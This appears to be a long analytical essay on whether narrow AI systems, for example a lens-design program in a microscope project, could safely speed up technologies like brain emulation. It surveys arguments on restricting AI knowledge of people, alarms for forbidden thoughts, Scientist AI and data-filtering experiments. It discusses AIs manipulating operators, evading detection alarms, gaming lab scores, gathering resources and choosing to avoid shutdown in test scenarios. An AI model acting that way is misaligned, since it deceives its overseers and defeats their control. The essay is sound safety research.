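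*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) goes further and presents general intelligence as all or nothing, like Turing completeness. A Turing-complete computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Ruthenis thought that the language models of the time lacked general intelligence, however clever they looked. If a user tells a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, the model answers 2. Ruthenis explains this as the model filling in a blank in a procedure it already has, whereas a general intelligence could devise new procedures.

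One reader made two good objections in the comments. The first was that Turing completeness is a very low threshold, and even Rule 110, a simple rule for turning one row of black and white cells into the next, meets it. If general intelligence has a threshold like that, AI may have crossed it decades ago. The second was that people once thought strategic games, language and art each required some core of generality, and then engineers found ways to break each into parts. Ruthenis replied that if true generality didn't exist, people would often meet animals whose successes they couldn't explain, such as an octopus that got what it wanted through a baffling series of actions. In fact, people can usually work out what an animal is doing. This suggests that human understanding is very broad, but it doesn't show that an AI would acquire the same breadth all at once.

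Ngo also expected a continuum between memorising and general intelligence. In a written summary from that September, he argued that a system that memorises more and more patterns eventually has to understand them more abstractly. Later he pressed Yudkowsky on where narrow systems would stop improving. He said that people of well below average intelligence are still general reasoners, and that AI would probably outdo them at research before it became general. He thought it would be odd if narrow AI then got stuck in the small gap between those people and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that it would get stuck below those people's level. Claude's protein designs are far beyond what such people could produce, so either Claude already counts as a general reasoner, which supports Bensinger's forecast, or Yudkowsky's suspicion was wrong.

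### Drexler's services model

A project to develop a technology doesn't have to rely on a single AI system, even if a single system would need general reasoning to do it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or proposing a circuit layout, with limited time and resources. Developers keep adding services, including some that help build more, until the collection covers nearly everything people want done. The collection as a whole could do what a general intelligence can do, though no part of it would need broad competence or long-term goals. Drexler also distinguishes the ability to learn from competence. One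 learning method may work in hundreds of fields, but developers can use it to train hundreds of separate systems that each know only one field.

In a technology project, one service might propose designs while others predicted how well the designs would work and looked for faults. People would decide what to build and do whatever no service could. Ngo relied on a similar idea when he told Yudkowsky that AI's impact should grow fairly smoothly because people would fill in the gaps it left at every stage.

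According to a reply attributed to Nate Soares, either the services are too weak to produce the technology, or at least one of them already contains a general intelligence, in which case dividing up the work has not removed the danger. The attribution is doubtful because Drexler calls the reply's author "GTP-Nate", apparently a play on GPT, which suggests that the text is an imitation of Soares's views rather than his own writing. Ruthenis also argues that a specialised research assistant needs general intelligence to produce anything new, and that any assistant that has it is a threat.

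The dilemma overlooks the engineers a project already employs, who can supply the general reasoning that invention requires. It is much more serious for a collection of services that runs without engineers. In the societies of specialists that Belova and colleagues propose, for example, a general intelligence would be most useful as the coordinating model.

In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger warns that people who pass information between the parts of a system do not necessarily understand it. If they also do physical work for the system, it could manipulate them into steps they would reject on reflection. This is a strong objection to a project in which people only carry messages and follow instructions, but it is weaker when they choose the task, understand the result and can test it before they use it.

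### An example: a faster microscope

Suppose a laboratory wants an electron microscope that images brain tissue ten times faster than existing ones, without losing the detail neuroscientists need to trace each neuron. The work might divide up as follows.

| Task | Is there a score to train an AI on? | Who does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how much detail the images must show | No, because it depends on what the scans are for | Neuroscientists |
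| Design the lenses that focus the beam | Yes: sharpness and field of view in a simulation | Engineers, who check that a workshop can make them |
| Develop a stain that makes cell membranes visible | Partly: contrast in the image, but every trial takes laboratory work | Chemists |
| Slice the tissue and load the slices | Partly: the share of slices lost or torn, but every trial uses up real tissue | Technicians and mechanical engineers |
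| Keep the sample in focus at high speed | Yes: sharpness, first in simulation and then on the machine | Control engineers |
| Clean up the fast, noisy images | Yes: the match with a slow, clear scan of the same tissue | Imaging specialists, who look for invented details |
| Buy the parts and build a prototype | No | Engineers and suppliers |
| Find out why the prototype's images are blurred | No, because nobody has a complete list of possible causes | The whole team |
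| Check that people can still trace neurons in the images | Yes: agreement with tracings by experts | Neuroanatomists, who make those tracings |

Four of the nine tasks have a score that developers can calculate with little computation, though for two of them someone must first prepare examples. Two more have a score that requires laboratory work every time, so a system could learn from hundreds of trials but not from millions. The other three have no usable score.

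The blurred images are the sort of unforeseen problem that the objection relies on. The faster machinery might shake the sample, or the stronger beam might damage it. Or the lens might be meant for flat slices when the cutter leaves them slightly wrinkled. In that case the lens program and the cutter would both work as their developers intended, but the lens wouldn't suit the slices. Finding such causes requires thinking about lenses, knives and chemistry together, which a person does in this project.

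So the project needs general reasoning, but none of its AI systems does. The lens program doesn't need any knowledge of chemistry, and the program that cleans up images doesn't need to identify them as images of a brain. A microscope is a favourable example, because companies already build them and engineers know most of what can go wrong. A technology with no predecessor would have many more problems like the blurred images, and fewer people experienced enough to solve them.

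### The limit on speeding up a project

The tasks left to people limit how much time AI can save, as they did with AlphaFold. Let $p$ be the fraction of a project's time that goes into the part AI takes over, and let that part become $s$ times as fast. The whole project then becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. If design takes 20% of the project and becomes instantaneous, $S = 1/0.8 = 1.25$, so a ten-year microscope project would still take eight years. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. To double the speed of the project, AI would have to make half of the work instantaneous, and to make it ten times as fast, nine tenths.

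The gain is smaller still if several tasks run side by side. Suppose chemists need three years to develop the stain while the engineers spend two on the lenses. An instant lens design would then save no time, because the engineers would have to wait for the chemists.

The gain can also be larger than the formula gives, because better designs can shorten the rest of the work, which the formula treats as fixed. Suppose the ten years consist of two for design, six for building and testing three prototypes one after another, and two for setting up the finished machine. If AI makes design instantaneous and the designs are so good that the first prototype works, the project takes four years, which is 2.5 times as fast. The formula doesn't apply to a design that people would never have found, since there is no slower project to compare it with.

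Yudkowsky expected AI to make only modest contributions before it became general. He told Ngo that it would enable "marginally new things" that depend on one ability people lack, but not whole new things that depend on many different ones. A faster microscope would be only marginally new, but it could still be very valuable to anyone who wants to scan brains.

Using AI that is superhuman in one science would not be a pivotal act by itself, and in *AGI ruin* Yudkowsky denies that any use of AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. He argues that if people can't already stop everyone from building dangerous AI, they need a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves. He adds that people have looked for a safe use that would be enough, and nobody has named one. Their failure is weaker evidence against a slow chain of ordinary inventions than against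 a single decisive act. But a slow chain would leave time for rivals, and limiting one project to safe uses does not stop another from building something dangerous six months later.

Developers in a hurry will therefore be tempted to automate the diagnosis and planning too. They would then be using a general reasoner, and the project's safety would depend on whether they could confine the reasoner's abilities to microscopes.

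### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compares this hope to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The comparison seems to be his own and goes back at least to 5 September 2021, when he described it to Ngo as a metaphor he sometimes used. He repeated it in *AGI ruin*. In 2023 Ruthenis used it to explain why developers could not remove an AI's ability to deceive while keeping its ability to engineer nanotechnology.

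Training favours whatever patterns drive red cars well, such as ways of steering, judging distances and predicting what other drivers will do. None of these depends on the paint, so the developers get a system that can also drive blue cars, whether or not they want one. Yudkowsky allowed that developers might align the system to refuse to drive blue cars, and that it might never drive one, but he claimed it would still be able to if something directed it towards one.

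Yudkowsky also gave Ngo some evidence that abilities generalise more widely than people expect. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson had thought that AI would need separate training for many specific domains. GPT-3 then generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued AI would. He also recalled that the language model Transformer-XL learned from passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000.

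Red and blue cars differ only in colour, which has nothing to do with driving, but nobody has shown that chemistry and persuasion are as similar. A sceptic could just as well compare them with driving a car and playing the violin. The existing evidence also tends to show abilities spreading to similar tasks. Transformer-XL generalised from short texts to longer ones, and OpenFold from familiar protein shapes to unfamiliar ones. GPT-3 is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but its developers trained it on text about nearly everything.

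Ngo suggested that people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. But he thought Ngo was making the opposite mistake, treating connected abilities as separate. He argued that people prove theorems by reusing ways of thinking that once served for making stone axes and dealing with other people. If Ngo knew how they did it, Yudkowsky said, he would find it more plausible that a theorem-proving AI could learn to make axes and manipulate people. Yudkowsky could not explain the shared ability in detail. He said that people might need exercises to see it, but that he had not worked out which ones.

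Ruthenis tries to fill this gap by arguing that general intelligence has no separate domains to specialise in. Even within mathematics, different fields study objects that behave very differently. A system that could invent a new field could therefore master unfamiliar ideas in general, and could work out deception too. Deleting its knowledge of deception would not help for long, because it could reinvent the idea. This argument is fairly persuasive for a system that invents new fields of knowledge, but the microscope project does not require any of its AI systems to do that.

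### Systems that optimise only a design

The lens program searches for the best design without considering what that design will do in the world. It has a set $X$ of possible lenses and a simulation that gives each lens $x$ a score $f(x)$ for sharpness. It looks for the lens with the highest score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x).$$

A system that pursues an effect in the world would instead compare possible actions by their expected consequences:

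$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \mathbb{E}\left[U(w) \mid a\right].$$

Here $a$ is an action, $w$ is the state of the world that results, $U(w)$ is how highly the system ranks that state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the outcomes the system treats as possible. Such a system could calculate that misleading its operators leads to a state it ranks highly. Misleading operators can't help the lens program, because its simulation doesn't contain any. Bensinger makes a similar point about the Go program AlphaGo, which considers sequences of board positions rather than states of the physical universe.

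Yudkowsky told Ngo that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its programmers call it. Even a lens design has effects, since engineers may build the lens. He also described the dangerous kind of thinking abstractly, as a search for inputs that lead to high-scoring results, and the lens program fits that description too. But he agreed that it matters what the search covers. He was willing to consider systems that reason about cause and effect only within one preprogrammed domain, in a separate part of the program. He also thought that analysing data the AI had not helped collect was more dangerous than pure mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than doing experiments. He objected that he knew of no pivotal act that required only the safer kinds of work.

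The safeguard has weaknesses. The lens program might exploit a mistake in the simulation and return a lens that works only there, which would waste money but wouldn't threaten anyone. More seriously, training a very large system might produce a general planner inside it, if planning helped with design. Yudkowsky thought developers could do something like this by accident, while Ngo thought it very unlikely unless training pushed strongly in that direction. A small program with a handwritten simulation leaves little room for such a planner, so developers can reduce this risk by using the simplest system that works.

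The stain and the slices are harder to handle safely because their scores come from a laboratory. The people who run the tests affect the scores, so a system could in principle raise its score by influencing them. If the system also chose its own experiments, it would learn how its actions change the world. Developers could make such influence harder by withholding knowledge about people from the system, or they could let chemists choose the experiments and accept slower progress.

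### Why a general reasoner would be dangerous

Bensinger argues that the danger lies in plans, using the example of fast whole brain emulation, one of the technologies that the proposal hopes to produce. Suppose a plan were picked at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, and we knew only that it would succeed in inventing this technology. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Success at such a hard task usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to work if it includes steps to gather resources and eliminate potential threats. People use resources, and they are a potential threat because they could build a rival AI.

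The plan could come from a mind that doesn't hate people, because the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding interference, help achieve very different goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Developers do not pick plans at random, but Bensinger replies that current training methods are on course to produce systems whose plans resemble random successful ones more than they resemble the plans of brilliant humans. Humans have largely similar values and ways of thinking, which he argues depend on complicated machinery in the brain that nobody knows how to reproduce. His conclusion depends heavily on existing alignment methods working badly on such a system. Someone who thinks that ordinary training can give AI fairly reliable restraint could accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

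The danger also depends on how capable the system is and how long it can pursue a plan. Yudkowsky said that a general AI no cleverer than a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo imagined a system that handles experiments well for a few days but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, because its training never rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky considered such limits an obvious way to reduce the danger, but he warned that information about past events could leak through them. He did not think that all such measures together would make the system safe.

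If Bensinger is right that the danger lies in the plans, it also matters how much of the planning the AI does. A general reasoner told to invent brain emulation would plan the whole project, and people might not be able to tell what each step was for. The lens program supplies one lens design, and engineers who understand lenses decide whether to build it and what to do next.

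## Keeping a scientific system ignorant of people and of AI

Even if a system has to reason generally to invent technology, its developers could still try to control which subjects it reasons about. They might let it learn everything about optics or materials but keep it from thinking about people, other AI systems or itself. They would mainly try to prevent human modelling, which means representing what people believe, want and will do. To deceive its operators, an AI has to predict what they will notice and believe, which is hard if it knows nothing about them. The system might still be able to think about people, just as Yudkowsky's driving program is able to drive blue cars, but the developers would only have to make sure that it never used that ability.

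### Reasons to keep minds off limits

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that models minds only in ways its developers have approved. The name comes from the behaviourist psychologists who followed B. F. Skinner and avoided discussing what goes on inside a person's head.

Yudkowsky hoped that this restriction would prevent several problems. The AI could not psychologically manipulate its programmers, and it would not simulate a person in so much detail that the simulation became sentient. Self-improvement would also be somewhat harder, because it requires thinking about a mind. The AI could still understand materials and machines extremely well, perhaps well enough for a pivotal act. Few other known restrictions seemed likely to make an AI safer without making it useless.

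Most other alignment work, such as getting the AI to accept correction, would still be necessary. Developers would also lose some obvious ways of telling the AI what they want, because an AI that can't model its users can't work out what they meant by an ambiguous instruction.

### Withholding the knowledge

The simplest method is to never teach the system about people. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, calls such a system "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He describes training a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while people use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that it is not reasoning about anything else.

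Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, planned for a harder case, in which developers already have an opaque AI that knows a great deal about the world and can write better AI systems. They would order it to write the smallest system that can still learn well. In symbols, they want

$$A^* = \arg\min_{A} L(A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(A) \geq P_0,$$

where $L(A)$ is the length of a description of system $A$, $P(A)$ is its score on a broad set of tests after suitable teaching, and $P_0$ is the pass mark. "MDL" stands for minimum description length.

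Drexler expects this process to strip out facts about the world, because they take up space and a teacher can easily put them back. Infants, for example, start learning without any vocabulary. The distilled system couldn't guess the missing words, because it can't work out from logic or mathematics which language its makers speak. The process should also remove any plans the original AI had for the outside world, without anyone having to find or understand them first, because such plans contain many specific facts that learning doesn't require.

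The developers would then turn copies of the empty learner into specialists:

1. They teach each copy one field from material they have checked, and keep a record of what it receives.
2. They can distil the trained specialist a second time, so that it keeps its skill but can no longer learn.
3. They start every task from the same saved state, so the specialist does not accumulate information from one task to the next.
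4. They connect several specialists to do work that none could do alone.

In Drexler's example of an engineering system, one program talks to the users and another turns their requests into a physical specification. The programs that generate and test designs receive only that specification. Another program saves good designs in a catalogue, so the system improves with use even though the design programs store nothing about the users. In the microscope project, the lens program would receive the beam's energy and the required sharpness, but no English text.

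Distillation would probably remove knowledge of people more thoroughly than knowledge of AI. Drexler expects the learner to retain some of the formal sciences, which include logic, statistics and computer science. The learner must also still be able to improve AI systems, because the tests require it. Drexler concedes that these techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because the specialists could combine into a broad system, as with the societies that Belova and colleagues propose.

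### An alarm for thoughts about minds

A system might start modeling people even if nobody taught it to, so most versions of the plan include a way to detect this. Arbital's version requires a reliable way to detect when the AI is trying to model a human, including when it models something that humans have partly affected. Almost everything in a laboratory fits that last description. For example, a microscope might shake every weekday at nine because the staff are arriving, and a system that predicts the shaking has begun to model the staff.

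Arbital describes a simpler version of the problem, called epistemic exclusion, which is to build an AI that never learns what is in your basement, whatever else it learns. This is difficult because facts are connected. For example, an AI that forecasts your electricity bill will do better if it works out that there is a freezer in the basement.

People could instead approve each new subject before the system studies it. That might work for an AI whose methods its developers understand completely, but people could not keep up if it proposed a new subject every second.

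Hubinger points out that even if a STEM AI models only its science, it could create another model that covers other subjects. For example, a system that keeps a microscope in focus might train a small network to predict vibrations, and that network might learn to recognise footsteps. He suggests that developers could either try to prevent the system from searching internally for ways to achieve something, or allow only searches that score each output by a fixed standard and ignore its later consequences. He hopes these limits would be easier to enforce on a system that doesn't model humans, because modelling an agent may make a system more like an agent.

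Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a 2022 comment. If someone insisted on building a system to develop nanotechnology for a pivotal act, he thought the best design was a single AGI that tried to accept correction and thought only about nanotechnology and its one intended use. It would start with no knowledge of minds, and an alarm would go off if it used its general reasoning to think about them. He preferred this to a group of AIs that watch one another for deception, because those AIs would have to think about minds, adversaries and lies all the time.

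The alarm would have to end the whole line of research. If the system were only interrupted and then allowed to continue, a forbidden thought would eventually escape detection. An alarm with an independent 95% chance of catching each one has only about a 36% chance of catching all of the first twenty ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Yudkowsky expected the system to end in disaster even with a strict alarm, though he considered it much safer than the AIs that spy on one another.

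### What the restriction costs

A commenter on Arbital's article about the behaviorist genie thought the idea improbable for two reasons. The commenter would be shocked if developers accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter also found it hard to imagine an AI that developers could control only until it started thinking about people, because that would suggest a deep fault that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

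The second criticism is a good reason not to rely on ignorance as the only safeguard. The strength of the first depends on the field. AlphaFold loses nothing by lacking knowledge of psychology, and neither would a lens program. But ignorance would make a system far less useful if it has to plan a project or understand vague instructions, and systems of this kind most need restricting.

Ignorance also rules out some of the most useful work. Hubinger says STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that can't be used for alignment research, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans or about how to align AIs with them. He worries that its inventions could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned. Developers could have the system work on technologies that help with alignment, such as whole brain emulation, but he thinks it's quite unclear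 how far this is possible or how much it would help.

Emulation is an awkward choice for a system that must not model minds. The system could trace a neuron through a stack of images without knowing what the person believed. But people would have to check whether the finished emulation thinks like the original person, because that does require knowing what the person believed. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 comment raised the same difficulty about nanotechnology, asking how anyone could know that a pivotal technology can be designed without thinking about minds.

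### How the knowledge could return

Scientific writing contains a lot of information about people. A paper on batteries may explain that drivers want cheaper cars, and a patent describes what rival companies have already claimed. Removing the prose and keeping the measurements would help, but the problems the system is given to solve can also reveal information. Drexler notes that in some fields a series of tasks carries information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. Someone who received only orders for microscope parts could learn roughly how large human hands are.

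A model can also learn from very little data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. A stronger reasoner might work out things that no document states. Drexler admits that it may be "extraordinarily hard to judge" how much a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world, and Ruthenis argued that a general reasoner could reinvent deception from scratch.

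Today's strongest models learned from much of the internet, including a great deal of text about people and AI, and methods that suppress knowledge after training are fragile. Developers who want an ignorant system would therefore have to train a new one from scratch and give up whatever general ability it would have gained from ordinary text.

### Experiments with filtered training data

Several groups have tested a modest version of the idea by removing one subject from a model's training data. Most wanted to make openly released models safer, since anyone can retrain them.

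In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material on hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. All the models trained on the same amount of text. The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of hazardous biology, and their unrelated abilities did not measurably suffer.

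The ignorance was also durable. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not undo it, although the same training quickly undid a rival method that suppresses knowledge after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of deliberate retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. But they could still answer questions on the subject well when given a passage that contained the answer. A scientific system that reads laboratory reports or searches the literature would come across many such passages.

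Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They tried removing whole documents and also hiding individual medical tokens while keeping the surrounding text (token filtering). With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but was not noticeably worse at biology questions. So developers can separate even closely related subjects to some extent.

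In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and also repeatedly adjusted it during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

Language models are only a rough guide to specialised scientific systems. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins but left them about as good at predicting others. The gap was larger in bigger models.

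The filtered models still improved on viral proteins as they grew, even though they fell further behind the unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, scoring them by how closely the predicted ranking matched laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, so the filtered models made about 36% of the gain, presumably by applying what they had learned from other proteins. Filtering did most of its damage on one family of viruses, and the largest filtered model did almost as well as the unfiltered one on some others. A developer who cares about the system's total knowledge of a filtered subject, and not just how far it lags behind other models, should expect that knowledge to increase as the system grows.

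Retraining the largest protein model on the missing sequences restored its performance for about $80 of computing. That is a problem for an openly released model, but it matters less to a project that keeps its system under guard, because the staff don't want to teach it the missing subject. They worry instead that the system will infer the subject from what it already knows. Of the results in these experiments, the gains on unseen proteins come closest to testing that.

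None of these groups removed a subject as widespread as people. Hazardous biology and medicine are recognisable topics, so a filter can remove them and leave most of the text. But people wrote nearly all of the text, and much of it is about them. Thoroughly filtering out people would leave little except measurements, sequences, proofs and computer code. That might be enough to train another AlphaFold, but probably not a system that can plan research.

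Discussion of AI is easier to remove from training data than information about people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the main training data, and trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They gave this model and an ordinary one, trained without the filter, scenarios in which an AI had to choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. On the main set of questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, the rates were 40% and 22%.

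Adding fictional documents about well-behaved AIs worked better. When these were about 1% of the training data, the rate of misaligned choices fell to 9% on the main set of questions and 6% on the second, without any filtering. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results don't show what a capable system would do with real power. They are still evidence against relying on ignorance alone. An AI that has read about good behaviour may be safer than one that has read nothing about AI, but teaching it how to treat people means letting it think about them.

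### Removing goals instead of knowledge

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, proposes with Cohen and other colleagues a system called Scientist AI, which may know about everything, including people, but has no goals of its own. It would explain the world and answer questions without trying to change anything. Carlsmith's narrow "scientist AI", by contrast, gets its safety from knowing only one field.

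The system has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If $D$ is the data, $T$ a theory and $y$ a possible answer to question $q$, the ideal output is

$$P(y \mid q, D) = \sum_{T} P(y \mid q, T)\, P(T \mid D).$$

The system weights each theory's prediction by the theory's probability. For the prototype microscope with blurred images, suppose the system gives a 60% probability to vibration, 30% to damage from the beam and 10% to wrinkled slices. A heavier table would fix the blur with 90% probability if vibration is the cause and 5% otherwise. The system then reports a 56% chance that the table will help, and the engineers decide whether to buy one.

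Such a system could predict how a liar behaves without wanting to lie. Bengio and colleagues would keep its training objective independent of its effects on the world, so it could not improve its score by making a prediction come true. They would also ask some questions about an imaginary world in which the system does not exist or has no influence, because a forecast of an election, for example, might change the result. *AI Safety* (2026), a later description, adds that if a company claims its product is safe, the training data should record only that the company said so, and the system would then have to judge the product's safety for itself.

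Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI to speed up research, check the actions that other AIs propose, and help develop safer superintelligence. Scientist AI could therefore work on alignment directly, which STEM AI cannot do.

The main criticism is that a predictor too easily becomes an agent. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and telling it the results. Critics also suspect that a sufficiently powerful predictor would form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its model of the world could have the same effect as goals.

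Defenders reply that training still matters, because rewarding a system for the long-term results of its actions selects for skill at achieving them, while rewarding accurate answers does not. This reply is fair for questions about one lens or one experiment. It is weaker if people ask for a complete plan to develop a new technology and follow it without understanding it, because Bensinger's worry about dangerous plans would then apply even if the planner had no goals.

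Developers can restrict both an AI's goals and its knowledge. Bengio and colleagues mention narrowing an AI's knowledge to one field as another way to reduce risk. AlphaFold already has both restrictions, and a project that needs only predictions like AlphaFold's has no reason to remove either.

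## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is the best-known technology that a single-domain AI might help build. Much of the work consists of narrow tasks, such as tracing one neuron through thousands of images, and people can check the results.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write just like the diarist, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the diarist would remember the event or admit to having forgotten it.

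### Why emulated researchers might help

An emulated person would start with that person's values, so developers would not have to write human values down or train them into a machine. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies, and that brains tolerate small disturbances. A malicious emulation would also be less dangerous than a malicious AI written from scratch, because it would start at roughly human ability, which has not enabled anyone to take over the world.

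If engineers uploaded one good researcher, they could run many copies, each working on a different problem. According to Eth, Robin Hanson has estimated that emulations might typically think roughly 1,000 times faster than biological people.

According to Eth, Bostrom's main objection is that emulation would only postpone the dangerous step. AI written from scratch will eventually surpass any emulated brain, so humanity would face two risky transitions instead of one. Eth agrees that the second transition would be riskier, but would rather have fast, clever emulations manage it than biological people. He argues that if emulations could not make such an AI safe, unaided humans would be even less likely to do so.

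The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether emulations deserve more trust than AI. Researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and they will have tested the model far more thoroughly. It is also hard to predict how even a very decent person would behave after becoming software.

### Preserving and imaging the brain

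Current methods destroy the brain they scan. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it up and photograph the pieces through microscopes. The images must resolve details about 15 nanometres across to show individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Functional MRI works on living people but resolves only details of about 100,000 nanometres.

Laboratories can already preserve small brains, and pieces of large ones, well enough to map their wiring. But nobody knows which molecules must also be preserved and labelled for an emulation to work. If a laboratory scanned someone's brain and later discovered that it should have labelled another protein, it would be too late to add the label. A specialised AI could suggest fixatives and stains, but technicians would have to test each one on real tissue, which takes weeks to prepare.

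Electron microscopes supplied the images for nearly all existing connectomes (maps of neurons and their connections). These images show cell shapes in great detail but reveal little chemistry. In expansion microscopy, technicians instead embed the tissue in a gel that swells to between 16 and 24 times its original width. A light microscope can then resolve synapses, and fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins.

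*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost roughly $100 billion. The most advanced expansion microscopy method would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Pairing it with an existing type of microscope that works 56 times as fast would reduce this to 16,000, and the cost to perhaps $4 billion. However, the fast microscopes do not yet produce sharp enough images to trace every neuron, so these lower figures depend on an instrument that nobody has built. The paper describes its estimates, which were made with Claude's help, as rough.

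A specialised AI could help design the missing instrument, as the lens program would in the microscope project, but it could not supply 16,000 finished microscopes or the 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers that a one-year scan would require.

The scan would also produce an enormous amount of data. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, each millimetre contains $10^5$ steps, so a cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ voxels (three-dimensional pixels). The whole brain therefore contains

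$$1.2 \times 10^6 \times 10^{15} = 1.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ voxels}.$$

At one byte per voxel, this comes to 1.2 zettabytes, enough to fill 1.2 billion one-terabyte drives. Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or about two bytes per voxel. They also report AI-based methods that compress such images by a factor of up to 128, which would shrink 1.2 zettabytes to about 9 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte).

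If the brain has 170 trillion synapses and each takes about 100 bits to describe, its wiring diagram occupies roughly 2 petabytes, about 600,000 times less than the images it is traced from. A laboratory could save storage by discarding images as soon as its software had traced them, but it could not check them later for a feature that the software had not recorded.

### Tracing the neurons

Software then has to trace each neuron from image to image and find its synapses. The table shows researchers' progress on this and on recording living neurons, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

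| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete connectomes | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | Fewer than a million | Whole brains imaged, with proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | A female brain and a male central nervous system | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, mostly not proofread | About a million |
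| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small samples, in clinical settings |

The cubic millimetre of mouse brain comes from the visual cortex and contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain. Software found 523 million synapses in it. But mouse neurons are bigger and branch more than fly neurons, so a person needs 40 hours or more to proofread the tracing of one, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. In the human sample, proofreaders have finished only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

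Proofreaders look for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or joined two into one. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading.

The proofreading estimate is already out of date. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, an AI system trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER evaluates whether the result looks like a real neuron. Schons says it reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If it did so across a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate for proofreading would fall to between $90 million and $260 million, about as much as imaging. Making proofreading free would then cut the remaining cost by only about half.

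E11 Bio, a nonprofit, instead makes neurons produce distinctive combinations of proteins, so that each neuron appears in its own colour and software can match its fragments. Schons thinks researchers could use these colour codes, expansion microscopy and PATHFINDER to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although the same essay also suggests a cost in the low hundreds of millions. Extrapolating to humans gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome.

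Tracing neurons is very well suited to a single-domain system because the input and output are well defined and human tracings provide ground truth. The main prerequisite still missing is software accurate enough to trace billions of large mammalian neurons with almost no human help, and specialised AI already provides much of it.
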